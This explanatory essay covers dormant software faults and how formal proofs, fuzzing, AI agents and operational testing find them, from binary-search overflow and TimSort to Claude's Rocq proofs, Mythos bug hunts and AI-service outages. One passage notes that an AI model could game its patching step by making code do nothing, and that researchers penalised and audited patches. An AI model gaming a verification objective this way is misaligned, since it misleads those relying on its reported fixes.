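The sum, 2,249,999,999, is more than a signed 32-bit number can hold, so the computer gets −2,044,967,297. Half of that is still negative, so the program looks for an item at a position that doesn't exist. In Java it stops with an error, while in C the result is unpredictable.

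Bloch says the overflow can occur in lists of 2^30 items (about a billion) or more. The minimum is actually 2^30 + 1, because the two positions in a list of exactly 2^30 items add up to at most 2^31 − 2, which still fits in a signed 32-bit integer. Nobody in the 1980s expected lists of that size, but they were common at Google by 2006.

Bloch's repair adds half the difference between the two positions to the lower one, which never produces a number above the higher position. He also proposed a repair for C and C++, but it depended on behaviour that the C standard doesn't guarantee, and he corrected it in 2008.

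Jon Bentley's proof of his binary search missed an overflow bug because it assumed numbers of unlimited size. The program adds two list positions to find their midpoint, and two positions of up to 2^31 − 1 can add up to nearly 2^32, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer. An attempted proof for 32-bit numbers would have failed at that addition, and interval analysis would have flagged it. Testing missed the bug for two decades, and exposing it would have required a list too big for the computers of 1986. Joshua Bloch concluded from the bug that programs must be tested as well as proved correct, which is good general advice but an odd lesson to take from this case.

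### The sorting method that would not verify

Researchers found a fault in TimSort, Java's standard method for sorting objects, because they couldn't complete a proof. They had already verified two simpler sorting programs and wanted a harder one. De Gouw and de Boer estimate that billions of computers, phones and cloud services use TimSort.

TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, called runs, and merges them. It keeps the lengths of the runs still to be merged in a small table. By design, each run should be longer than the next one, and longer than the next two combined. If this holds, the lengths grow so fast towards the start of the table that 40 places are enough for any list Java can hold.

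After adding a run, the program merges runs until the last three entries obey the rule. The programmers assumed that the earlier entries would then obey it too. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, give an example where they don't. Suppose the table holds 120, 80, 25 and 20, and a run of 30 arrives:

1. The run of 25 is shorter than 20 + 30, and shorter than 30, so the program merges 25 with 20. The table now holds 120, 80, 45 and 30.
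2. The last three entries are fine, because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. The program stops merging.
3. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the rule no longer holds at the start of the table.

The induction failed because the rule held before the step but not after it. This could still have been harmless if the table had room to spare, so the researchers constructed the worst possible lists. They found that one with 67,108,864 (2^26) items needs 41 places in the table, which has only 40, so Java crashes.

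The maintainers had already seen a milder form of the problem. After an earlier bug report, they raised the table's size for mid-sized lists from 19 places to 24, which was enough for those lists but didn't fix the broken rule.

De Gouw and colleagues repaired the program by making it check four entries instead of three. They then used a tool called KeY to prove that it always finishes without an error, though not that it sorts correctly. Even this limited proof took over 500 lines of specification. Python's developers adopted the repair, while Java's kept the old merging method and enlarged the table again. In 2018, other researchers found that some of the new sizes were still too small.

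### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Proofs of this kind used to take too much work for most software. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) note in *Pre-QED* that it took about two person-years to write and twenty to verify. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

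In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published machine-checked proofs that Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Lim and colleagues describe the method:

1. The libraries already had small test programs, called harnesses, through which fuzzers feed them data. An automated system combines a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It builds in checks that turn invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour into crashes.
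2. From this program and mathematical descriptions of the processor and of Linux, the system generates a theorem, which is essentially that the harness never crashes.
3. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, in the proof language Rocq.
4. Rocq's kernel, a small program that doesn't depend on Claude, accepts or rejects the proof.
5. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library and proves the new version.

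Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that found hundreds of bugs, some of which had escaped detection for years. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach.

An AI model might cheat at step 5, since the easiest way to stop a program crashing is to make it do nothing. The researchers therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every change. Step 4 doesn't need these precautions. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it.

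Comparing Claude's few weeks with seL4's twenty person-years isn't quite like for like, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while most of Claude's proofs show only that a harness doesn't crash. Some harnesses check more, for example that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original.

Researchers have verified the kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, with Claude's help. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports 6,657 lines of code and about 1.6 million lines of proof, or about 240 lines of proof per line of code. That is ten times the ratio for the seL4 kernel, although the xv6 proof also extends down to the hardware level. People designed the overall argument, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The researchers found 11 bugs in xv6,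 including some that would crash it.

### Inputs above the limit

Claude's proofs for the libraries cover every input smaller than 64 MB. That is an enormous number of inputs, nearly all of which no computer will ever process, but the proofs provide no evidence about an input of 65 MB. This matters for dormant faults, because many of them depend on size:

- A signed 32-bit count of bytes overflows at 2 GB, which is 32 times the limit.
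- The binary search fault needs just over 4 GB if each item takes four bytes, or 64 times the limit.
- The TimSort fault needs 2^26 items. Even at one byte each they would fill exactly 64 MB, just outside the proof.

So a library could contain any of these faults and still have a valid proof, unless a small input can make the library build something much larger in memory. Lim and colleagues point out that the limit is a setting. Anyone can raise it, but then has to regenerate the theorem and redo the proof, which may be harder or impossible.

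Owners of a system can also enforce the limit, since few programs need files of 64 MB or more. If a program refuses such files before passing them to the library, the proof covers every size of input the library will receive.

The more serious restriction is that each proof covers only what its harness does. Lim and colleagues give an example of a library that reads data from a stream. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, which is safe for every input. But the reading function compares each request with the total size of the data instead of the amount left. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. Reading twice is normal, and the fault stays dormant only because the harness never does it.

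One proposal is to write harnesses that let the input decide which functions to call, in what order and with what values, while ruling out calls that the library's rules forbid. A proof would then hold for every program that uses the library properly. Such harnesses have been published for 29 libraries as a challenge, because the proofs are harder when the prover has to handle call sequences of any length and values that persist from one call to the next.

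With the 787's fault, a harness that handled one request and stopped would leave a tick counter near zero, however large the input. A proof over sequences of any length would have to cover tick 2^31. If the program instead read the time from the operating system, a short harness might be enough, because the theorem covers every response that the model of Linux allows. If the model allows any clock reading, that includes the reading on day 248.

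### Faults in verified systems

A proof depends on its assumptions, including that the specification, the model of the computer and the program that checks the proof are correct. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues investigated how often such assumptions fail. They reviewed and tested three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results.

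Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. One crash in Verdi was a typical dormant failure. If a server had been offline long enough, the others sent it everything it had missed in one message, which was too big for the receiving buffer.

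In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in the language Lean that compressing and then decompressing data of less than 1 GB returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kirancodes describes removing the proofs and documentation and having a Claude agent attack the code. The agent found no memory errors in the verified part in about 106 million fuzzing runs.

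A dormant failure was found in the Lean runtime, the support code that every Lean program uses and every Lean proof assumes is correct. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can state that its contents are 2^64 − 1 bytes long, and adding 24 to that overflows a 64-bit integer and gives 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them.

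The agent also found that lean-zip's archive reader, which no proof covered, runs out of memory when a file gives a false size.

Models of hardware can also be wrong. The xv6 researchers found a bug in the standard mathematical description of RISC-V on which their proof relied. Verifying the compiled program at least removes the need to trust the compiler, and this is becoming possible on more common processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for an entire Linux program on x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers.

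These cases are a good reason to test verified software, particularly the assumptions behind its proofs. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for those assumptions that automatically detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified checker for use inside the Linux kernel, which its developers fuzzed to test the proof's assumptions. About 64 million altered inputs produced no crashes, hangs or memory errors, while the same campaign exposed five bugs in an unverified checker that does the same job.

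Formal checkers cannot determine whether a specification states the right requirement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Lim and colleagues, who are academics, have come to the same view. A proof that the 787's software never crashes might have missed the fault, as would a fuzzer that checks only for crashes. Signed overflow is undefined in C, so the checks built into Claude's test programs would normally count it as a crash, but C allows an unsigned counter to return to zero. To rule out the fault, engineers would have had to specify that a healthy unit never enters failsafe mode, however long it has been running.

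### Proofs about neural networks

A neural network is also a program, and tools can prove some things about it. One standard test case is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. A typical property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. A proof covers every combination of distances, angles and speeds in the stated ranges, including those that no aircraft has met.

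For image classifiers, the property usually checked is robustness. A verification tool takes one picture and tries to prove that changing its pixels, each by no more than a small set amount, will not change the classifier's answer. The proof applies only to that picture and its close variants, so each new picture needs its own proof.

Many tools start with interval analysis, which works out the range of each neuron from the ranges in the layer before. These ranges quickly become too wide. Suppose two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, and the network outputs their difference. The true output is always 0, but interval analysis treats the neurons as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1. Better tools keep track of these relationships. If that isn't enough, they split the problem into cases. The most common type of neuron outputs zero for a negative input and passes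 a positive one through unchanged, so each neuron whose input could be either negative or positive gives two cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2^300 cases, though a good tool can rule out large groups at once.

Researchers have compared neural network verification tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. α,β-CROWN won every round from 2021 to 2025. The competition's problems have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. But a proof is much easier when only a small part of the input can vary, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers in the 2023 round, which are closer in design to language models, had fewer than 100,000 parameters, less than a millionth of the number in a language model with 100 billion.

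Most of these tools also treat arithmetic as exact, while real networks round at every step. In 2020, Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to construct images that fooled networks despite proofs of robustness. Bentley's proof of binary search also assumed exact arithmetic, so it missed an integer overflow.

Even a tool that could handle the largest language models would need a formally stated property to prove. "Close, straight ahead and approaching" can be written as ranges for a few numbers, and "clear of conflict" is one of five possible outputs. Nobody has found a comparable way to write "the model never misleads its user" as a condition on a model's inputs and outputs.

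## AI agents that search software for untested conditions

Someone has to state a property before using a prover, or write a test program before using a fuzzer. An AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, can start from the source code and a one-sentence request. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found two old faults this way, one in the video software FFmpeg and one in the operating system OpenBSD. Both faults appear only when a number is far outside its usual range, and developers had fixed them by then. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains how the faults work.

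### A counter that reached its own marker

The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices made up of 16-by-16-pixel blocks. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes uses pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both blocks are in the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each position belongs to.

The slice counter has 32 bits, but the table's entries have only 16, so they can hold at most 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the whole table with 65,535, as a marker for "no slice owns this position". Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so slice numbers stay far below the marker. But nothing limits the counter, and in a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0, the last is number 65,535. If a block in that slice checks a position outside the picture, the marker there matches the slice's number. FFmpeg then treats the position as a real neighbour,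 writes outside its memory and crashes.

The marker dates from 2003 but became dangerous only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do more with it than cause a crash.

### Two comparisons that should never both be true

The OpenBSD fault is in its code for TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the data it sends. The receiver can report which ranges of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. The numbers are 32 bits long and return to zero after the largest, so OpenBSD decides which of two comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works if they are less than 2^31 apart, which is half the range.

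A circle of 100 numbers shows what happens otherwise. Here one number comes before another if the way forward from the first to the second takes fewer than 50 steps. Suppose the only gap starts at 10, the highest number reported so far is 20, and a new report starts at 65:

- From 65 forward to 10 is 45 steps, so 65 comes before the gap.
- From 20 forward to 65 is 45 steps, so 65 comes after everything reported so far.

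OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported range was plausible, but not its start. One comparison led it to delete the only gap on its list, and a second led it to try to attach a new gap to the last one. Because the list was now empty, the whole machine crashed.

OpenBSD had used this feature since 1998 and published the correction on 25 March (OpenBSD, 2026). heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* reports that the correction took three lines and that the developers classed it as a reliability fix. The article casts doubt on whether the fault was as dramatic as the headlines suggested. It may not have been as a security hole, but it had survived 27 years of use and review in a system known for careful code.

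### The search and what it cost

Anthropic's researchers used the same simple procedure for every program:

1. The model rates each source file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting faults.
2. Separate agents start on different files, highest ratings first. Each has the program and its source code but no internet connection, and a short instruction to find a security vulnerability.
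3. The agent reads the code, guesses at a fault and runs the program to test the guess. It ends with either a report and an input that reproduces the fault, or a statement that it found nothing.
4. Another agent judges whether the reported fault is real and important.

About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD found the 27-year-old fault and produced several dozen other findings. They cost under $20,000 in total, or several hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the fault cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

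### The line that tests had run five million times

Automated tools had reportedly run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. This figure comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), and news sites such as PiunikaWeb (2026) repeated it. Carlini and colleagues do not mention it in their technical account. Anthropic doesn't identify the line or the tools, or explain whether it counted tests or executions.

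A line of code can run five million times in far fewer than five million tests. A high-definition frame has 8,160 blocks, so a line that runs once per block would reach five million executions in about 20 seconds of ordinary video. Five million separate tests would be more impressive, though SQLite's own fuzzer runs that many in 13 minutes. Google (2014) gives better evidence of how heavily people had tested FFmpeg. The company had fuzzed it continuously for two years, on 500 processor cores at first and later on 2,000, and the fault was already dangerous by then.

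Either way, the example shows that knowing how often a line has run gives little information about which values it has handled. By the rule of three, five million clean tests would put the risk of failure below 1 in 1.6 million for videos like those tested, but presumably none of the tests included a frame with 65,536 slices.

### Working backwards from the condition

A fuzzer guided by branch coverage gets no feedback that favors adding more slices, because the sixth leads to the same branches as the fifth. Someone who reads the code can notice that one number has 32 bits and the other 16, work out the value at which they collide, and build a single input that produces it, with hardly any more effort for a large value than for a small one.

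An agent that builds an input and observes the program crash on it has also shown that the failing state is reachable, which induction alone doesn't show. If the agent finds no crash, that doesn't prove the program has no failures.

An agent with the source code of the 787's generator software could plausibly have spotted the 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second and calculated when it would overflow. Anthropic's procedure might still have discarded the finding in step 4, which removes valid faults that affect "one in a million users" in obscure situations, because an airliner left on for eight months would have looked like such a situation. Anyone searching for dormant faults would do better to ask for them explicitly and drop this filter.

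Another obstacle is unfamiliar software. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay co-written by David Lie and published on Schneier on Security, argues that such models work best on code like their training data and are probably weakest on industrial controls, medical devices and older embedded systems. Aircraft generator software belongs in this group. The essay calls for wider access to the models so that specialists in these fields can help. In October 2026, Anthropic opened its most capable models to more security professionals.

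### Tests of what a program should do

Both faults ended in a crash, so testers did not need a subtle oracle to recognize them. To detect a wrong answer, testers need a rule that right answers satisfy, for example that decoding an encoded message always gives back the original. A property-based test checks such a rule on generated inputs. Good rules are hard to think of, but language models can now derive them from a program's documentation and code.

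In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had a Claude agent write property-based tests for 100 Python packages. The agent produced 984 bug reports. One test checked that a function in the numerical library NumPy never returned negative samples from a distribution with no negative values. The function sometimes did, because it subtracted two nearly equal numbers and lost most of the accurate digits. NumPy's maintainers accepted a fix.

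The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80 percent that a model rated highest, and judged 28 valid. From this they calculate a cost of $9.93 per valid fault. If none of the lowest-rated 20 percent were valid, the cost would be about $12.40, which is still very low.

In some of the invalid reports, the agent had misread what a programmer intended. For example, it reported that a function for calculating Easter returned dates that were not Sundays. The maintainers replied that this was deliberate, because of differences between calendars, though they agreed it was confusing.

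In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (October 2026), Naziri, Qin and colleagues applied the same method to ten programs, including compilers and databases, and reported 180 faults. Developers confirmed 109, including 44 that other people had independently reported, and rejected only 3. They have not yet responded to the rest. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught errors, so a crash detector would have missed most of the faults. In the database ArangoDB, for instance, a function that replaces text returned a missing value instead of an empty text, but only when the original text was empty.

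One agent needed to find out whether the job scheduler cronie had read a line as a setting or as a job. Cronie does not report this, but it accepts at most 1,000 settings. The agent's test therefore wrote 1,000 settings, added the line and checked whether cronie reported an error, which would mean it had read the line as a setting.

Specialised fuzzers still found more compiler crashes. Two of them found 27 in total and the agent's tests found 4, with no overlap, so the methods complement each other. Property tests also depend on somebody having described the right behaviour. Documentation supplied the rule for 78 percent of the agent's tests, but it rarely specifies that a unit should still work on day 249.

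### Tests written when the code changes

At Meta, language models write tests when an engineer submits a change. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) distinguishes hardening tests, which pass now and guard against later mistakes, from catching tests, which expose a mistake in the change itself and so should pass on the old version and fail on the new one.

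*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22,126 generated tests. In the most productive method, a model infers the purpose of a code change, lists ways the change could go wrong and creates a broken version of the old program for each. It then writes tests that distinguish these versions from the original. Of these tests, 6.4 percent passed on the old program and failed on the one with the actual change. The figure was between 0.8 and 2 percent for hardening tests written without knowledge of the change.

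Most of these failures occur only because the engineer changed something on purpose. After automatic filters and human review, the researchers asked 41 engineers whether a particular difference was intended. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures in service. Dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most. The researchers learned to take a failure more seriously if a list had become empty or a value had gone missing even though nobody had changed the code that set it.

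Comparing software versions suits faults like the one at NATS in 2023, since a test with the right duplicate waypoint would have passed on the 2018 software and failed on the 2021 rewrite. But it misses faults that are present in both versions. If the 787's counter was too small from the start, for example, no later comparison would have revealed it.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

Planting faults in a program makes it possible to count how many a search misses. In August 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of 63 planted faults and repaired 43. They also found real faults that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and a later analysis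 counted 25.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is an average over every successful submission, including patches and assessments of other tools' warnings. The seven teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted fault they found. The $6,600 figure overstates what one team would need, since all seven were searching for the same faults, but it is a better guide than $152 to the cost of a search.

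Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran ordinary fuzzers on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 faults, so more than half could be found without AI. The teams' systems found 22 faults that the fuzzers missed. Fifteen of these were in tasks that pointed the systems to a recent change in the code, which greatly narrows the search.

Two of the faults that gave the systems trouble are especially relevant to dormant failures. One caused a crash only on the second execution, so systems that ran their input once discarded a correct finding. The other was a signed overflow, as the 787's error is thought to be. The usual memory checker doesn't detect signed overflows. Several teams had included a checker that does, but only one handled the fault correctly.

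### Confirmation depends on the oracle

Schneier and Lie complained in an April 2026 essay that Anthropic had shown its successes without a false-alarm rate. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) partly answers this. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source projects as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 to be real, and 1,094 to be as serious as the model had estimated.

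| Source | Kind of finding | Main judge | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Memory errors in Firefox, found by an earlier model | Memory checker | 112 of 112 |
| Anthropic | Findings rated serious | Security reviewers | 1,587 of 1,752 |
| Maaz and colleagues | Broken properties the agent chose to report | Researchers | 28 of 50 |
| Naziri and colleagues | Broken properties before filtering | Researchers | 9 of 30 |
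| Becker and colleagues | Unexpected changes in behaviour | Engineers | 8 of 41 |

The table is only a rough comparison because the models and the amount of filtering differ. Still, the rate is highest where a program can check the agent's findings, and lowest where someone has to know what the code was meant to do. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly for this reason, and say they can confirm those almost perfectly but not errors of logic. A memory checker would not have flagged the failure in the 787's units, because they shut down by design.

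### Missed faults and slow repairs

Outside competitions, nobody knows how many faults an agent has missed. In June 2026, Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* reported that another company's agent had found 21 more in FFmpeg for about $1,000. Some may overlap with findings Anthropic had not yet published. If searches the size of Anthropic's find the OpenBSD fault an average of once each, about 37 percent of them will miss it by chance.

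Fixing faults takes longer than finding them. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had told open-source maintainers about an estimated 530 serious faults, and they had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, but several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that fix their own code have moved faster, using another Claude model to fix over 2,100 faults in three weeks.

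Agents can also write patches, but these need careful review. Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on the competition's faults, a minimal one from the winning team's system and the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code. Between 38 and 46 percent of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. When the fault was an endless loop, a common mistake was to stop it after a fixed number of iterations, which leaves the cause in place and adds a new limit that the program can reach.

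## Rehearsing unused paths in the software around an AI model

An AI assistant is a model surrounded by ordinary software, which sends each request to a server, stores the conversation, counts usage, filters replies and switches to a backup when something breaks. AI agents now read that software for faults, but reading won't find all of them. Several failures of AI services began on paths nobody had tried under real conditions. Operators can find more faults by making the live system do things it rarely does, such as lose a server or run at its limit, while engineers watch.

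### A monitoring change that overloaded only large clusters

OpenAI runs its models on hundreds of clusters, groups of servers managed by the program Kubernetes. Each cluster has a data plane, which does the work for users, and a control plane, which administers the servers. On 11 December 2024, engineers installed a service to collect measurements from the control planes. The service disrupted all of OpenAI's products for more than four hours (OpenAI, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, 2024).

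The new service made every server send requests to its cluster's control plane, and each request took more work in a larger cluster. If the work per request is proportional to the number of servers, the total work grows with the square of that number. A cluster 50 times as large as the test cluster would put 2,500 times the load on its control plane. Engineers had tried the service in a test cluster the day before and seen no problem. They had also checked how much memory and processor time it used in every cluster, but not its effect on the control planes.

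A DNS cache on each server then hid the damage. Programs in a cluster use DNS to find each other, and DNS depends on the control plane, but servers could keep using stored answers until they expired over about 20 minutes. The whole rollout took 29 minutes. If engineers had waited half an hour after changing the first few large clusters, they would probably have seen the failure while most of the others still worked. Pauses in a staged rollout need to be longer than the lifetime of any cache entry that could mask a fault.

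Engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, just as customers began to notice. They needed the control planes to remove the new service, but these were too overloaded to respond. The first cluster recovered 80 minutes later and the last at 7:38 pm. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* (2024) describes saturation as an extremely common failure mode in incidents.

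OpenAI promised to set up emergency access to the control planes and to run tests in which engineers would deliberately release bad changes to check that the system reversed them. Six months later, a routine operating system update disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network, and about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed at the peak. Recovery took longer because OpenAI again lacked an emergency tool, this time one for restoring a server's network connection.

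### Backups that could not carry the load

Three OpenAI outages involved the loss of database replicas, live copies that share the work of answering requests. In one, in February 2023, a cloud provider took the main database down for maintenance, and a standby took over as planned. But the provider had scheduled maintenance on replicas in the same period, according to OpenAI's *Outage on all models* (2023), and a major outage followed. In another, that November, maintenance made both replicas of a different database fail together, and at the worst point 75 percent of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI promised in *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* to have enough spare capacity to get through future maintenance.

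On 19 July 2026, maintenance removed a replica of the database behind OpenAI's identity service, leaving too little capacity in that region. According to ilert's *OpenAI*, an incident-management software vendor's summary of the company's own account, automatic failover moved too little traffic to other regions. Engineers began moving traffic by hand after 38 minutes, and service was back to normal after 57.

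The capacity a system needs is easy to calculate. Suppose three replicas share the work equally and each is 70 percent busy. If one disappears, the other two need to run at 105 percent. To survive the loss of one replica out of n, none of them can be busier than:

(n − 1) ÷ n

That is 50 percent for two replicas, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Caches can make this calculation wrong, as they did in July. If the share of requests a cache answers falls from 90 to 80 percent, the database's share doubles from 10 to 20 percent. An engineer can do the calculation on paper, but only removing a replica under full load will show whether the caches still answer enough requests and the failover moves enough traffic.

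### Faults that made the answers worse

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes three faults at Anthropic that made some of Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. The service stayed up, so the faults were harder to notice than an outage would have been.

The first, on 5 August, sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. It affected 0.8 percent of that model's requests until a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic raised the share, which peaked at 16 percent on 31 August. The second was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

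The third fault had been dormant. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of one) a probability, and the surrounding software picks from the likeliest. It went wrong in four steps:

1. On Google's TPU chips, some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so two operations could disagree about which token was likeliest. That token sometimes dropped out.
2. In December 2024, engineers added a workaround for one form of this problem.
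3. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and deleted the workaround.
4. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. A fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong ones, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together).

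Before deleting a workaround, engineers can run the fast method and an exact one on the same inputs, at every batch size in use, and compare the results. Nobody has to judge whether an answer reads well. Anthropic has since switched to the exact method, which is slightly slower.

Anthropic's existing tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token. Each fault also had different symptoms on different hardware, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) notes that outside commentators stressed how difficult it is to serve a model on three hardware platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), engineers added another model to the list of those affected on 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared. Anthropic now runs quality tests continuously on its live systems.

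On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to discard old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software do this again on every later turn, so Claude lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The fault appeared only after such a pause. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that the change had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by the company's own staff. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

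A test for this fault takes seconds with a simulated clock. The tester moves the clock forward 61 minutes and sends three messages. The third request should contain the reasoning behind both new replies, but the faulty version would include only the reasoning behind the latest one. A test that stopped after the first message would miss the fault. Code review could also have caught it. When Anthropic later gave its review tool the change and the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the problem, though Opus 4.6 did not.

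### Restarting before anything goes wrong

Restarting a system is the simplest way to keep it out of conditions it has never reached. Engineers call planned restarts software rejuvenation. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software rejuvenation*, define this as gracefully stopping a program and immediately restarting it from a clean internal state. They worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories and had seen telephone billing software crash or hang after running for a long time. They argue that restarting a server when it is least busy increases the share of time it is available.

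Whether it does depends on how the risk changes with running time. Suppose a planned restart costs 2 minutes and a crash costs 60, and the chance of a crash is 1 percent in the first week after a restart and 5 percent in the second. Ignoring the small chance of two crashes, the expected loss is:

- Restart every week: 2 + (0.01 × 60) = 2.6 minutes a week
- Restart every two weeks: (2 + 0.01 × 60 + 0.05 × 60) ÷ 2 = 2.8 minutes a week

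Weekly restarts are slightly better here. If the chance stayed at 1 percent in both weeks, the second schedule would lose only 1.6 minutes a week, and restarting even less often would reduce the loss further. Dohi's *Analysis of Software Cost Models with Rejuvenation* derives the cheapest schedule mathematically for more realistic versions of this problem. *A comprehensive model for software rejuvenation* bases its model on measured workload and resource use on UNIX machines. An operator still needs failure data from its own system to use either model.

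For a hard limit like the 787's, or for the resets that Google Cloud recommends for B200 processors, the schedule hardly matters as long as every restart comes in time. Restarts should be staggered, though, to avoid the kind of overload that slowed recovery at Google in June 2025 and at OpenAI in December 2024.

Regular restarts also limit how long servers have been known to run. If an operator restarts every server on Sunday, none has ever run for eight days, and after the first missed Sunday they all do so at once. An easy precaution is to exempt one lightly used copy of each kind of server from restarts, so that it has always been running the longest. If it fails on day 66, the operator learns of the problem before the other servers have run nearly that long.

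### Causing failures on purpose

Netflix made deliberate failure routine with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours. Engineers who know that any server may shut down design their systems to tolerate it. Google runs larger exercises in which staff disable real systems, or pretend that an office is unreachable, to find out whether other teams can manage.

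The evidence for both comes mainly from experience. The companies can list weaknesses that the exercises exposed, but they can't easily show how many outages they avoided, because there is no otherwise identical company that skipped the exercises to compare them with.

Random shutdowns would have made the 787's fault harder to find. If each server has a 5 percent chance of being shut down on any day, its chance of running for 248 days is:

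0.95^248 = about 1 in 330,000

That protects the live service from the overflow, but it also prevents people from discovering the limit. Random shutdowns test how a system handles losing machines, while the long-running copy described above tests what happens when machines keep running.

Amazon's engineers have a similar worry but give different advice. They tell colleagues to avoid fallback code, a second way of doing a job that runs only when the first has failed and the system is already in trouble. In an early outage at Amazon, web servers that had lost a cache went straight to the database behind it and overloaded that too. The engineers prefer to make the normal path more reliable, or to send real traffic through both paths every day. This advice also comes from experience, though the OpenAI outage of July 2026 fits it well.

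The advice is harder to follow with AI models. An operator whose main model is unavailable may well prefer a weaker one to no service, and a second company's model protects against faults that every copy of the first shares. An operator who keeps a backup model can send it a few percent of ordinary requests all year round.

### Cloudflare's repairs

After its outages in November and December 2025, Cloudflare put other work aside for a programme called Code Orange. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) covers the plan for how changes reach the network, what each service does when another fails, and how engineers get access in an emergency.

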